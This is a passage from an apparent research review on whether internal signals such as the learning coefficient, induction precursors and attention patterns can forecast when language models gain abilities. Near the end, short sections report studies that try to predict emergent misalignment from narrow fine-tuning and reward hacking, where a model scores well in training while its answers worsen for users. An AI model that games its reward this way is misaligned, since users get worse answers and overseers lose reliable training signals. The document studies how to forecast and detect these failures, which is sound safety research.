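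Public checkpoints can't show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. All five sets of Pythia models acquired induction between the same two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. Howe writes that there is only one public run for each configuration, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Those runs have the same gap between checkpoints, however. In Howe's own experiment the slowest seed took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, and a similar spread could easily fit inside that gap. The false-alarm rate can't be estimated from these models either, because all the ones Howe examined acquired induction.

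The smallest Pythia model that Howe examined later lost part of its induction ability, with its prefix-matching score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A correct forecast of when an ability will appear therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

The successful forecasts all come from one author, Howe, who trained 118 language models on one consumer graphics card. The networks in the main experiments had two layers, the languages were artificial, and induction was the only ability tested. Howe registered the predictions in a personal repository, where the time stamps show that each rule came before its results, but no outside party held the predictions or supervised the runs. Howe also had the advantage of knowing the precursor from the start, because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out the circuit. For most abilities that developers would want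 to forecast, nobody has yet identified a comparable early component.

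## Does the learning coefficient reveal stages of training, and does it give warning?

Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient without knowing which circuit a network is forming, so it might give warning of abilities that nobody has reverse engineered. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same function. Neural networks are such models, since doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

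### What the coefficient measures

Take a minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of it. The volume V of this set shrinks as ε shrinks, and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent that describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor that some minima require. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the interval from 0.20 to 0.02 for w², but only from 0.63 to 0.20 for w⁴. The minimum of w⁴ is more degenerate because w can move further before the loss rises noticeably.

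When several parameters each add their own term to the loss, their contributions to λ add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of parameters in effective use. It differs from curvature, since 100w² has much higher curvature than w² but the same coefficient.

Watanabe defined the learning coefficient for a whole model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it for the neighbourhood of a single minimum, so that researchers can compare checkpoints. They treat this local learning coefficient (LLC) as a measure of complexity, roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the tolerated error is halved.

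### How the theory predicts a sudden switch

Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive, giving more weight to settings that fit the data. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Watanabe's free energy formula approximates how much of the posterior lies around a given minimum after n samples:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss at the minimum, and a lower F means a higher probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 50.

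| Samples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 395 |
| 8,100 | 855 | 855 |
| 20,000 | 2,050 | 1,495 |

The two are equal when 0.05n = 45 log n, which happens at about 8,100 samples. Because probability is proportional to e^(−F), the switch is abrupt. At 8,000 samples the simple solution is about 80 times as probable as the complex one, and at 8,200 the complex solution is almost 90 times as probable as the simple one. Both losses and both coefficients are therefore enough to calculate approximately where the switch will happen. The formula omits smaller terms, which matter most when n is small.

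### Why samples are not training steps

The dataset size n differs from training time, since a network can train for thousands of passes over a dataset of fixed size. The two are easy to confuse because networks also tend to move from simple solutions to complex ones as they train.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of transition in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a plane, and at many of the points where the gradient is zero, these directions form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the features, and a hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048, compared with 0.069) but a higher coefficient (8.5, compared with 7), because representing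 the sixth feature fixes three parameters that are free in the pentagon, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient.

According to the free energy formula, the posterior should switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 samples. When Chen and colleagues drew parameters from the posterior at different sample sizes, the switch came between 600 and 700. Few predictions of a phase transition have been this precise, but this one was about Bayesian inference, not training.

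They then trained networks with gradient descent on 1,000 samples, starting near a four-cornered arrangement. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimated coefficient rose as the loss fell. Yet they never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at that sample size. The formula compares the two solutions but does not measure how easily gradient descent can get from one to the other.

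Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every transition seen in training corresponds to a possible transition of the posterior, but some posterior transitions may never appear in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. If the hypothesis is right, the theory could rule out some transitions in advance, but it wouldn't give the training step at which the others happen.

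### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises when the parameters wander around near a checkpoint:

1. Calculate the loss at the checkpoint, L(w*).
2. Starting from w*, take many small steps. Each one combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
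3. Average the loss over the points visited, and subtract L(w*).
4. Multiply the difference by nβ.

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly sampling is weighted towards low loss. Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n, because the average loss at that temperature approximates the free energy well. The localisation strength γ controls the pull back towards the checkpoint.

The one-parameter examples show why this works. Without the pull, the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to e^(−nβL(w)). For a loss of w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

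The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where mathematicians have derived the correct coefficients. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) found the expected pattern in smaller linear networks, but the curve fitted to those estimates is 11–13% below the theoretical values. Nobody knows the correct values for transformers, so researchers usually only compare two estimates to see which is higher.

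The method also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of training. If the sampler starts on a slope, it may simply move downhill. Some of Chen and colleagues' estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, although they were still in the right order. Why the estimator gives sensible results away from minima is an open question.

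The sampler's settings also need care. If the steps are too large, the estimate blows up, and if they are too small, it doesn't converge. If the pull is too weak, the sampler moves to a better solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the method for its ad hoc pull and long sampling runs, and proposes a different measure of local volume that needs only a few samples.

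### Five stages in two transformers

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that uses tools like the learning coefficient to study how networks form during training. Its best-known experiment is in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024, revised 2025), by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues. They trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They also trained a regression model with about 50,000 parameters to predict the output for a new input from example input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule.

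They fitted a smooth curve to the estimated coefficient and used its plateaus to divide each run into five developmental stages. They then looked for changes in the network that coincided with each stage.

| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | learned which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | began to use token positions; learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
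| Language | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads strengthened; coefficient fell |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed; in-context learning improved |
| Language | after 17,000 | no significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | got worse on unusually large inputs; coefficient fell |
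| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | same trend continued and spread to earlier layers; coefficient fell |
| Regression | after 320,000 | no significant change found |

The stages were fairly reproducible. All five seeds of the regression model went through the same five stages, and all five of the language model went through the first four. The last stage split further in three of the language runs. In the regression model, measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages, but the loss clearly showed two, so the coefficient added less there than the comparison with curvature suggests.

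The match between stages and changes is looser than it looks in the table. Several of the stages are long, and Hoogland and colleagues tracked many quantities, so they had a good chance of finding something that changed in each. They do report finding nothing in the final stages, which counts in their favour. They also acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the curve has to be to count as a plateau.

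### Coefficients for individual heads

A single coefficient for the whole network can hide changes in individual components. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head in the same kind of language model. For each estimate, they let the sampler change only that head's weights.

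The heads' curves started out similar and diverged during training. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape into groups that matched the heads' functions, such as attending to the previous token or performing induction. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more common token combinations, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, had lower coefficients.

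Researchers can also calculate the coefficient using the loss on a particular kind of text. The two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They checked by removing each head in turn, and the examples on which removing this head increased the loss most involved more punctuation and syntax. The coefficient therefore led to a correct prediction about what the head does. But that prediction was about a trained network, and the clustering used each head's curve over the whole run, so neither result shows that the coefficient gives warning during training.

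### Solutions that appear and then give way

The free energy formula has been most useful for explaining why a network might learn one solution and later abandon it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on regression sequences generated by M different linear rules. The network could memorise the M rules and work out which one applied, or use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule.

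Memorising gives the lower loss, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, while the memorised solution should become more complex. According to the formula, the posterior prefers the simpler solution until

log(n)/n < (difference in loss) / (difference in coefficient)

In the earlier example, the right-hand side is 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, and log(n)/n falls to that value at 8,100 samples. If training behaves similarly, the outcome should depend on the number of rules. With few rules, memorising is simpler and more accurate, so the network should memorise from the start. With more rules, it should approach ridge regression first and memorise later. With very many, it should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

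Networks trained on between 16 and 128 rules approached ridge regression and then turned away from it. With fewer rules they moved more directly towards memorisation, and with 362 or more they stayed with ridge regression. The estimated learning coefficient of the memorised solution rose with the number of rules, and it overtook that of ridge regression at around the number where this detour first appeared.

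The formula explains the order of the solutions but not the timing. Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficients from finished networks, and other researchers had already observed the detour. Some results also don't fit. The coefficient of the memorised solution unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules. The formula also implies that networks should eventually move away from ridge regression regardless of the number of rules, but those trained on many rules never did. Training may have been too short, or gradient descent may not follow the formula.

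### When the coefficient falls

Both the free energy example and saddle-to-saddle dynamics describe networks that become more complex, but the coefficient fell in three of Hoogland and colleagues' stages. In the regression model, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero as the coefficient fell. This left the output insensitive to many other parameters, which probably explains part of the fall. Hoogland and colleagues have no comparable explanation for the language model.

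Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a clearer case. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The coefficient rose quickly while the network learned to sort, then stayed level while both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. It fell when the heads divided the ranges between them. This also happened without weight decay, so the simplification didn't depend on an explicit penalty on large weights.

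If a solution has a lower coefficient and no higher loss, the two main terms of the formula favour it at every sample size, so they don't explain why the network would spend time on the more complex solution first. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the smaller terms could account for such transitions in Bayesian inference, but nobody has worked out how this would apply to training.

Grokking poses the same problem, because the memorising solution and the generalising one both fit the training data almost perfectly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, deal with it by separating the question of which solution the theory favours from the question of when training reaches it. They derived coefficients for two-layer networks that learn addition modulo p and square the input to each hidden unit. For a typical solution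 that uses all K hidden units, the coefficient is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, but only 3p − 1 free parameters, because scaling up the input weights and scaling down the output weights to match leaves the function unchanged. If a solution effectively uses only half of the units, its coefficient is half as large, provided it meets the other conditions of the theorem. In the theory, the generalising solution is favoured because it has the lower coefficient.

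In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the start of generalisation, but they attribute the timing to the optimiser and don't derive it from the coefficient. Calculating the coefficient required only training data, an advantage over measures such as Golwala's ILDR.

Lakkapragada tested whether the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, as the time a chemical reaction takes depends exponentially on its activation energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among these, the relationship went in the expected direction, but the fit explained little of the variation in timing. The same test on 60 networks like those of Chen and colleagues was inconclusive, because the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

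Even a close fit would not have been a forecast, because calculating the change in free energy required the learning coefficient after grokking. The analogy also suggests that the change in free energy is the wrong quantity, since the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on how much lower the final state is. Lakkapragada lists finding a way to estimate such barriers in networks as future work.

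### Finding changes without knowing the mechanism

Hoogland and colleagues present the coefficient as an "unsupervised" alternative to the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, because it can detect a change before anyone understands the mechanism. Their results partly support this, since the same procedure found stages in two quite different models and isn't specific to induction heads or linear regression. In the comparison of 53 measures on modular addition, the coefficient was also among the measures that most consistently recovered the phases of training.

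The coefficient doesn't identify what changed, however. In the language model, Hoogland and colleagues could recognise the induction circuit because Olsson and colleagues had already described it. If a new ability appeared, a researcher would know only that something had changed. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages. A dangerous but narrow skill might not affect the coefficient noticeably. Estimating the coefficient on text that requires the skill might help, but the researcher would need to know which skill to look for.

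It is also unsettled whether degeneracy causes the changes. The revised paper's title describes degeneracy as driving development, but the text leaves causation to future work. A new circuit could change the loss landscape as it forms, even if the landscape didn't cause it to form.

*Patterning* (2026) provides some evidence from interventions. It steered networks trained to check whether parentheses balance towards one of two algorithms, using changes to the training data that were chosen by targeting the algorithms' learning coefficients. It also reweighted the training text of a small language model to change which internal structures developed. These experiments show that calculations based on the posterior can predict some effects on ordinary training. They don't isolate degeneracy as the cause, because changing the data can affect a network in many other ways. The paper describes the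 link between the posterior and gradient descent as "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

Lau and colleagues cite a 2023 critique by Skalse, *My criticism of singular learning theory*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more favourable, and describes developmental interpretability as a search for predictive theories based on first principles. Barez and colleagues distinguish developmental interpretability from work on forecasting and consider its main aim to be understanding how behaviour develops, which fits the experiments so far better.

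### Could the coefficient serve as an alarm?

In the language model, the coefficient began to fall at step 6,500, and the stage in which induction heads formed began at step 8,500. An alarm that detected the fall immediately would have given about 2,000 steps' warning. In practice the warning would have been shorter, because the estimates are noisy and a peak can be identified only after the curve has turned down. Hoogland and colleagues fitted their smooth curve to the finished run, which a live monitor couldn't do.

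Signs specific to the circuit came at least as early. Previous-token attention had already risen a little in some heads before step 6,500. The heads that would form the induction circuit had also begun to interact, with heads in later layers reading information that heads in earlier layers wrote. The circuit was not yet visible in the model's outputs. But the researchers chose those heads because they knew which ones ended up in the circuit, so this sign depended on hindsight too.

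A fall in the coefficient also doesn't signal the same change in every network. It came before induction heads formed in the language model, but it accompanied a loss of robustness in the regression model and a division of labour between heads in the sorting network. To use a fall as a warning, a forecaster would need to know what usually follows one in the type of network being trained, and how often nothing follows. None of these studies set an alarm threshold in advance or measured a false-alarm rate.

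Tuning the estimator is another obstacle. Hoogland and colleagues chose its settings for the regression model by testing them on final checkpoints and then checking some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning. A monitor would have to use settings from an earlier run, which might not work on the new one.

Estimating the coefficient also takes a lot of computing time. Doing so at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Hoogland and colleagues found that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same procedure would take about 67,000 hours for a model with a billion. They later reduced the time for the smaller model to about two hours per run on Google's specialised chips by sampling less. At that rate, a billion-parameter model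 would need several hundred hours, which is feasible for a large developer. Researchers have begun to work at that size, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

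## Do internal precursors appear in larger models and on realistic tasks?

Internal precursors have appeared in larger models and on realistic tasks in a few cases. Certain attention patterns form before language models acquire grammar or recall facts, and researchers have confirmed by intervening during training that these abilities depend on the patterns. But none of these studies set a warning threshold in advance, and the evidence gets weaker as the models get larger.

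### Grammar in BERT

BERT, a masked language model, learns by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023; a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared pentagons and hexagons) trained the 12-layer version on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using three seeds. They tracked a structure that other researchers had found in fully trained BERT models, in which particular attention heads link grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds".

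They call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they take the word that shares the strongest attention with a given word, in either direction, as the attention head's guess at which word the given word grammatically depends on. They use the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation, and the score is the overall share of correct guesses. They measure grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 0.5.

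In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply later in the same drop, less than about 10,000 steps after the jump in attention. Both changes were also abrupt on continuous metrics, so harsh scoring does not explain the abruptness.

Syntactic attention is a precursor here rather than a progress measure, because it also jumps. It gives no earlier warning than the loss curve, which began to drop at the same time, although the loss doesn't indicate that grammatical ability will follow. Detecting the jump would also take up some of the warning time, because Chen and colleagues date each change at its point of greatest acceleration, which requires a later measurement. In the example they use to explain the method, that measurement comes 5,000 steps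 later.

To test whether grammar depends on syntactic attention, they added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ · Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the strongest attention any head places between the two words. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

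| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With suppression throughout training, neither jump was clearly visible. The third row suggests that this wasn't simply because the penalty damaged the whole model. The models in that row were much worse at predicting words than the suppressed ones, yet did as well on grammar as ordinary models. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, which is a little too strong, since the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' margin over guessing.

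When Chen and colleagues shifted the jump in syntactic attention by temporarily suppressing it, grammatical ability still rose after the jump. The strength of syntactic attention was much less informative. Among 25 published BERT models that differ only in their seed, it was uncorrelated with the BLiMP score.

In the same experiments, the suppressed models went through a different transition at around step 6,000, and lifting the penalty in the middle of it produced the worst models. This suggests that a developer who changes the training settings as soon as an alarm fires could do more harm than one who waits.

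### Recall of facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* Each person has a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The wording and order of the sentences vary, and the test uses wordings the model has not seen for that person, so it has to recall the fact rather than a memorized sentence.

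The model first learns which answers are possible. There are 200 universities, so a model that knows the list but nothing about any individual has a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, when predicting a person's university. The loss plateaus at this level for a long time before the model starts to learn who studied where. The plateau gets longer almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model attends increasingly to the person's name when it predicts an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this affects learning by saving the attention patterns from one run and training a second network from scratch that had to use them. The second network learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and it had no plateau with patterns from after the plateau. Their explanation is that until the model attends to the name, errors in the attribute can't be linked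 to the name during training, so the layers that store facts get little useful signal.

Attention to names therefore comes close to meeting all three of Nanda and colleagues' conditions. It rises gradually before the ability appears, and the experiment supports a causal link, although the experiment replaced all the attention patterns at once. But attention to names doesn't rise from the start. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning than those of an untrained network, because the model was attending to words that indicate the type of fact, such as "native of", instead of the name. Another part of the circuit, which combines the separate parts of a name, formed within a few hundred steps, too early to indicate when recall would begin. Nobody has established how much attention to names is needed for recall to begin.

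A researcher might forecast better from the relation between plateau length and population size, by timing the plateau for two small populations and extrapolating to a larger one. Real text complicates this because some people come up far more often than others. When Zucchet and colleagues made the person ranked i appear with a probability proportional to i^(−α), the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At α = 0.7, the most common person appears 25 times as often as the hundredth most common. Extrapolating from evenly distributed data would therefore predict the end of the plateau too late.

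The three phases also appeared in models with 163 million and 400 million parameters, and plateau length depended more on the data than on model size. This is encouraging for forecasting from small models, though Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that natural text produces similar plateaus. As soon as the models learned facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it.

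### Delayed generalisation in a seven-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with seven billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints from pretraining. For 10,000 training texts in each of four domains, they counted a text as memorised once its loss settled at a low level. They also lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks.

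Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts. The delay was longer for mathematics and code than for common sense and science. When Li and colleagues matched groups of texts to similar benchmark questions, accuracy on each group of questions jumped some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. They conclude that grokking happens in pretraining, but at different times for different data.

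The leaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly until the end of training. Accuracy on such a group has to jump at that checkpoint, however gradually the model improves overall. "Memorised" also has an unusual meaning here, since the model trains on most texts only once and its loss on a text can settle before it has trained on that text.

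The internal measure is the number of edits needed to turn one text's list of the main experts it uses in each layer into another text's list. If one text uses experts 3, 5 and 9 in successive layers and another uses 3, 7 and 9, the distance is 1. The average distance rose while the model was memorising and fell afterwards, as similar texts came to share experts. Its correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four domains, while training loss's correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

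But Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. At best, the measure therefore tracks an improvement already under way rather than predicting it. There are also very few checkpoints. In two domains the rank correlation has a magnitude of 0.9487, exactly the value for four checkpoints in perfect order except for one tied pair. With so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy, including the number of training steps.

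### Features across checkpoints

Besides an attention pattern or a choice of experts, a precursor can be a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a word ending. Watching a feature form requires identifying the same feature at different checkpoints, which is hard.

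*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) deals with this by training one dictionary on two or three checkpoints together. One such dictionary covered the billion-parameter Pythia model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word ending "-ans" became less important over training, with 53% of its combined effect at the first checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the third. The dictionaries were less accurate when the checkpoints were far apart. With only three checkpoints, the method can show that a feature appeared or faded, but not precisely when. For example, induction heads form entirely between the first two.

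*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses many more checkpoints (32) from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and analyses the matrix that turns internal activity into logits. A dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint fitted well but needed many more active features and gave no way to match a feature from one checkpoint to the next. A single dictionary covering all the checkpoints solved both problems.

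The final dictionary's failure suggests that measures derived from a finished network may not apply earlier in training. In modular addition, the final key frequencies also describe the circuit as it forms, but the features that describe a final language model may not describe its earlier checkpoints at all. The dictionary that worked had to be trained on checkpoints from throughout the run, so it couldn't be used to forecast during that run.

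### Misalignment during fine-tuning

Precursors should be easier to test in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning runs are shorter and cheaper, so developers can repeat them. One important case is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated situations too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for an abrupt internal change that would predict the onset of this misbehavior, but found none that was reproducible and consistently preceded it.

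Narrow fine-tuning made the models misaligned, but the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed a superficial difference from the data, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If such details determine whether a model becomes misaligned, a precursor found with one dataset may not predict misalignment with another.

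Predicting whether a model will become misaligned seems to be easier than predicting when. According to Barez and colleagues, some researchers have predicted misalignment from features in a model's activity that correspond to personas, and others have predicted a model's alignment from signals available before fine-tuning begins. Neither result gives the training step at which the behaviour changes.

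### Many abilities at once

Small networks trained on one task usually have one jump to predict. A language model acquires many abilities, and their jumps can disappear in the total loss. Suppose a model learns 100 abilities one after another, each over 1,000 steps, and the loss falls steadily by 0.01 during each. The total loss then falls in a straight line for 100,000 steps, even though the model learns each ability within 1% of the run.

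Kangaslahti and colleagues measured how well their method recovers such jumps in their nine-million-parameter addition network. When they grouped output digits by loss alone, at most 51% of any group involved a carry, compared with 97% when they also split the loss by direction of movement in parameter space. Splitting by direction also revealed breakthroughs in 36% of the groups after the average loss had levelled off, while grouping by loss alone revealed none.

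They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups also showed sudden changes that weren't visible in the ordinary loss.

This method could help researchers find abilities to study, but in its current form it couldn't warn of a transition during training, because it groups examples by their curves over the whole run. It also takes a lot of compute. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues took measurements every 20 steps. A full Pythia run at that rate would need 7,150 checkpoints instead of 154. They expect that applying the method to larger models will require using fewer checkpoints and choosing directions in a way that takes less compute,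 but fewer checkpoints would make the groups harder to distinguish.

Circuits also form at around the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues in which several kinds of specialised attention head, including induction heads, appeared in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. This period covers roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000, for which Pythia has only five checkpoints. An internal change during this period could be a precursor of any of several abilities, or of none of them.

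### How pretraining differs from grokking

The best progress measures come from studies of grokking, but pretraining repeats its data far less. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on about 3,800 pairs of numbers, repeated 40,000 times, whereas Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, most of them only once. Because nearly all the text is new, a model can't fit its training data perfectly long before it generalises, as in grokking, so excluded loss has no obvious counterpart in pretraining.

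Weight decay also plays a different role. In modular addition, it drives the slow change to the Fourier circuit after the network has fitted its training data. A language model's loss never approaches zero, so its training data keep changing the weights throughout the run. Barez and colleagues point to the same differences in data, repetition and weight decay, and say no study has shown that numerical results from grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

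The lack of known circuits may be a greater obstacle. Chen and colleagues knew which attention patterns to track because others had found them in trained BERT models, and Zucchet and colleagues relied on earlier work that had traced how language models recall facts. No such account exists for most abilities that would worry a developer, although general measures such as the learning coefficient don't require one.

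### One run or ten

Howe's intervals for induction came from 15 calibration runs. A developer usually trains a frontier model once, so they have no earlier runs with the same settings from which to learn a threshold or a typical lead time. *PolyPythias* gives some idea of how much this matters, because van der Wal and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each.

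For most runs, the seed made little difference to the overall course of training. Benchmark scores began to improve around step 1,000 at every model size. Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a five-state hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance. In the 160-million-parameter models, the last change of state came at about step 100,000, with a standard deviation of only 1,600 steps across seeds.

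These averages hide differences in what individual models learn. Agreement on individual benchmark answers between models with different seeds was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may explain why Baherwani and colleagues found that the same kind of model learned particular tasks at scattered times. A forecaster can expect a new run to make similar overall progress, but not to gain a specific ability at a similar time.

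In two of the ten largest models, the loss spiked and benchmark scores fell. The hidden Markov model assigned both runs an unusual sequence of states long before the scores dropped, so the weights contained an early sign of trouble. This is evidence that internal measurements can reveal a failing run, which is a different problem from forecasting a new ability.

Even so, the sign didn't lead to an early forecast. Van der Wal and colleagues predicted each model's final score from the number of checkpoints it had spent in each state. For the largest models, the fit was nearly perfect (an R² of 0.99) when they used the whole run, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction. The near-perfect fit also depends heavily on the two failed runs. The four smaller sizes, which had no failed runs, had an average R² of 0.46, close to the average of about 0.44 that random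 numbers would give with five states and ten runs. The method can evidently distinguish a failed run from a healthy one, but there's little evidence that it can rank the healthy ones.

The procedure also compares each run's statistics with those of the other seeds at the same step, which isn't possible with a single run. Smaller models might substitute for the missing seeds. Hidden Markov models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models also identified the two failures among the largest models, although the one fitted to the 14-million-parameter models did not. The largest successful jump in size was a factor of 13, and the test again used complete runs.

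### Forecasts made in advance

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, and that such signals need prospective tests before anyone can rely on them. In their main examples of an internal change preceding an ability, syntactic attention and the recall circuits, researchers established the timing from saved checkpoints. The interventions show that the ability depends on the precursor, but nobody used the precursor to predict when the ability would appear.

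Barez and colleagues describe work by Biderman and colleagues that uses smaller models, or early checkpoints of the same run, to predict whether a large model will memorise a particular text before it has finished training. Biderman and colleagues argue that misses matter more than false alarms, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm only wastes a trial run that uses little compute. Howe's 5% limit on false alarms would be the wrong priority in that situation. But these forecasts are based on what the smaller or earlier models have memorised, not on how memorisation works.

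Another project described by Barez and colleagues forecasts reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training while its answers get worse for users. The forecast uses measurements such as the diversity of the model's outputs and how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't 82% of the time. These measurements come from the training process but don't track a known circuit either.

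Howe's blind tests of the induction alarm are the clearest exception to Barez and colleagues' judgement, but the tests used two-layer networks and artificial languages.

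## Does looking inside forecast better than extrapolating from behaviour?

Most forecasts of what language models will be able to do are made by fitting a curve to the performance of existing models and extending it, without knowing which circuits produce that performance. Researchers have tried this on more abilities and larger models than they have mechanistic measures, but they usually use the two kinds of forecast to answer different questions.

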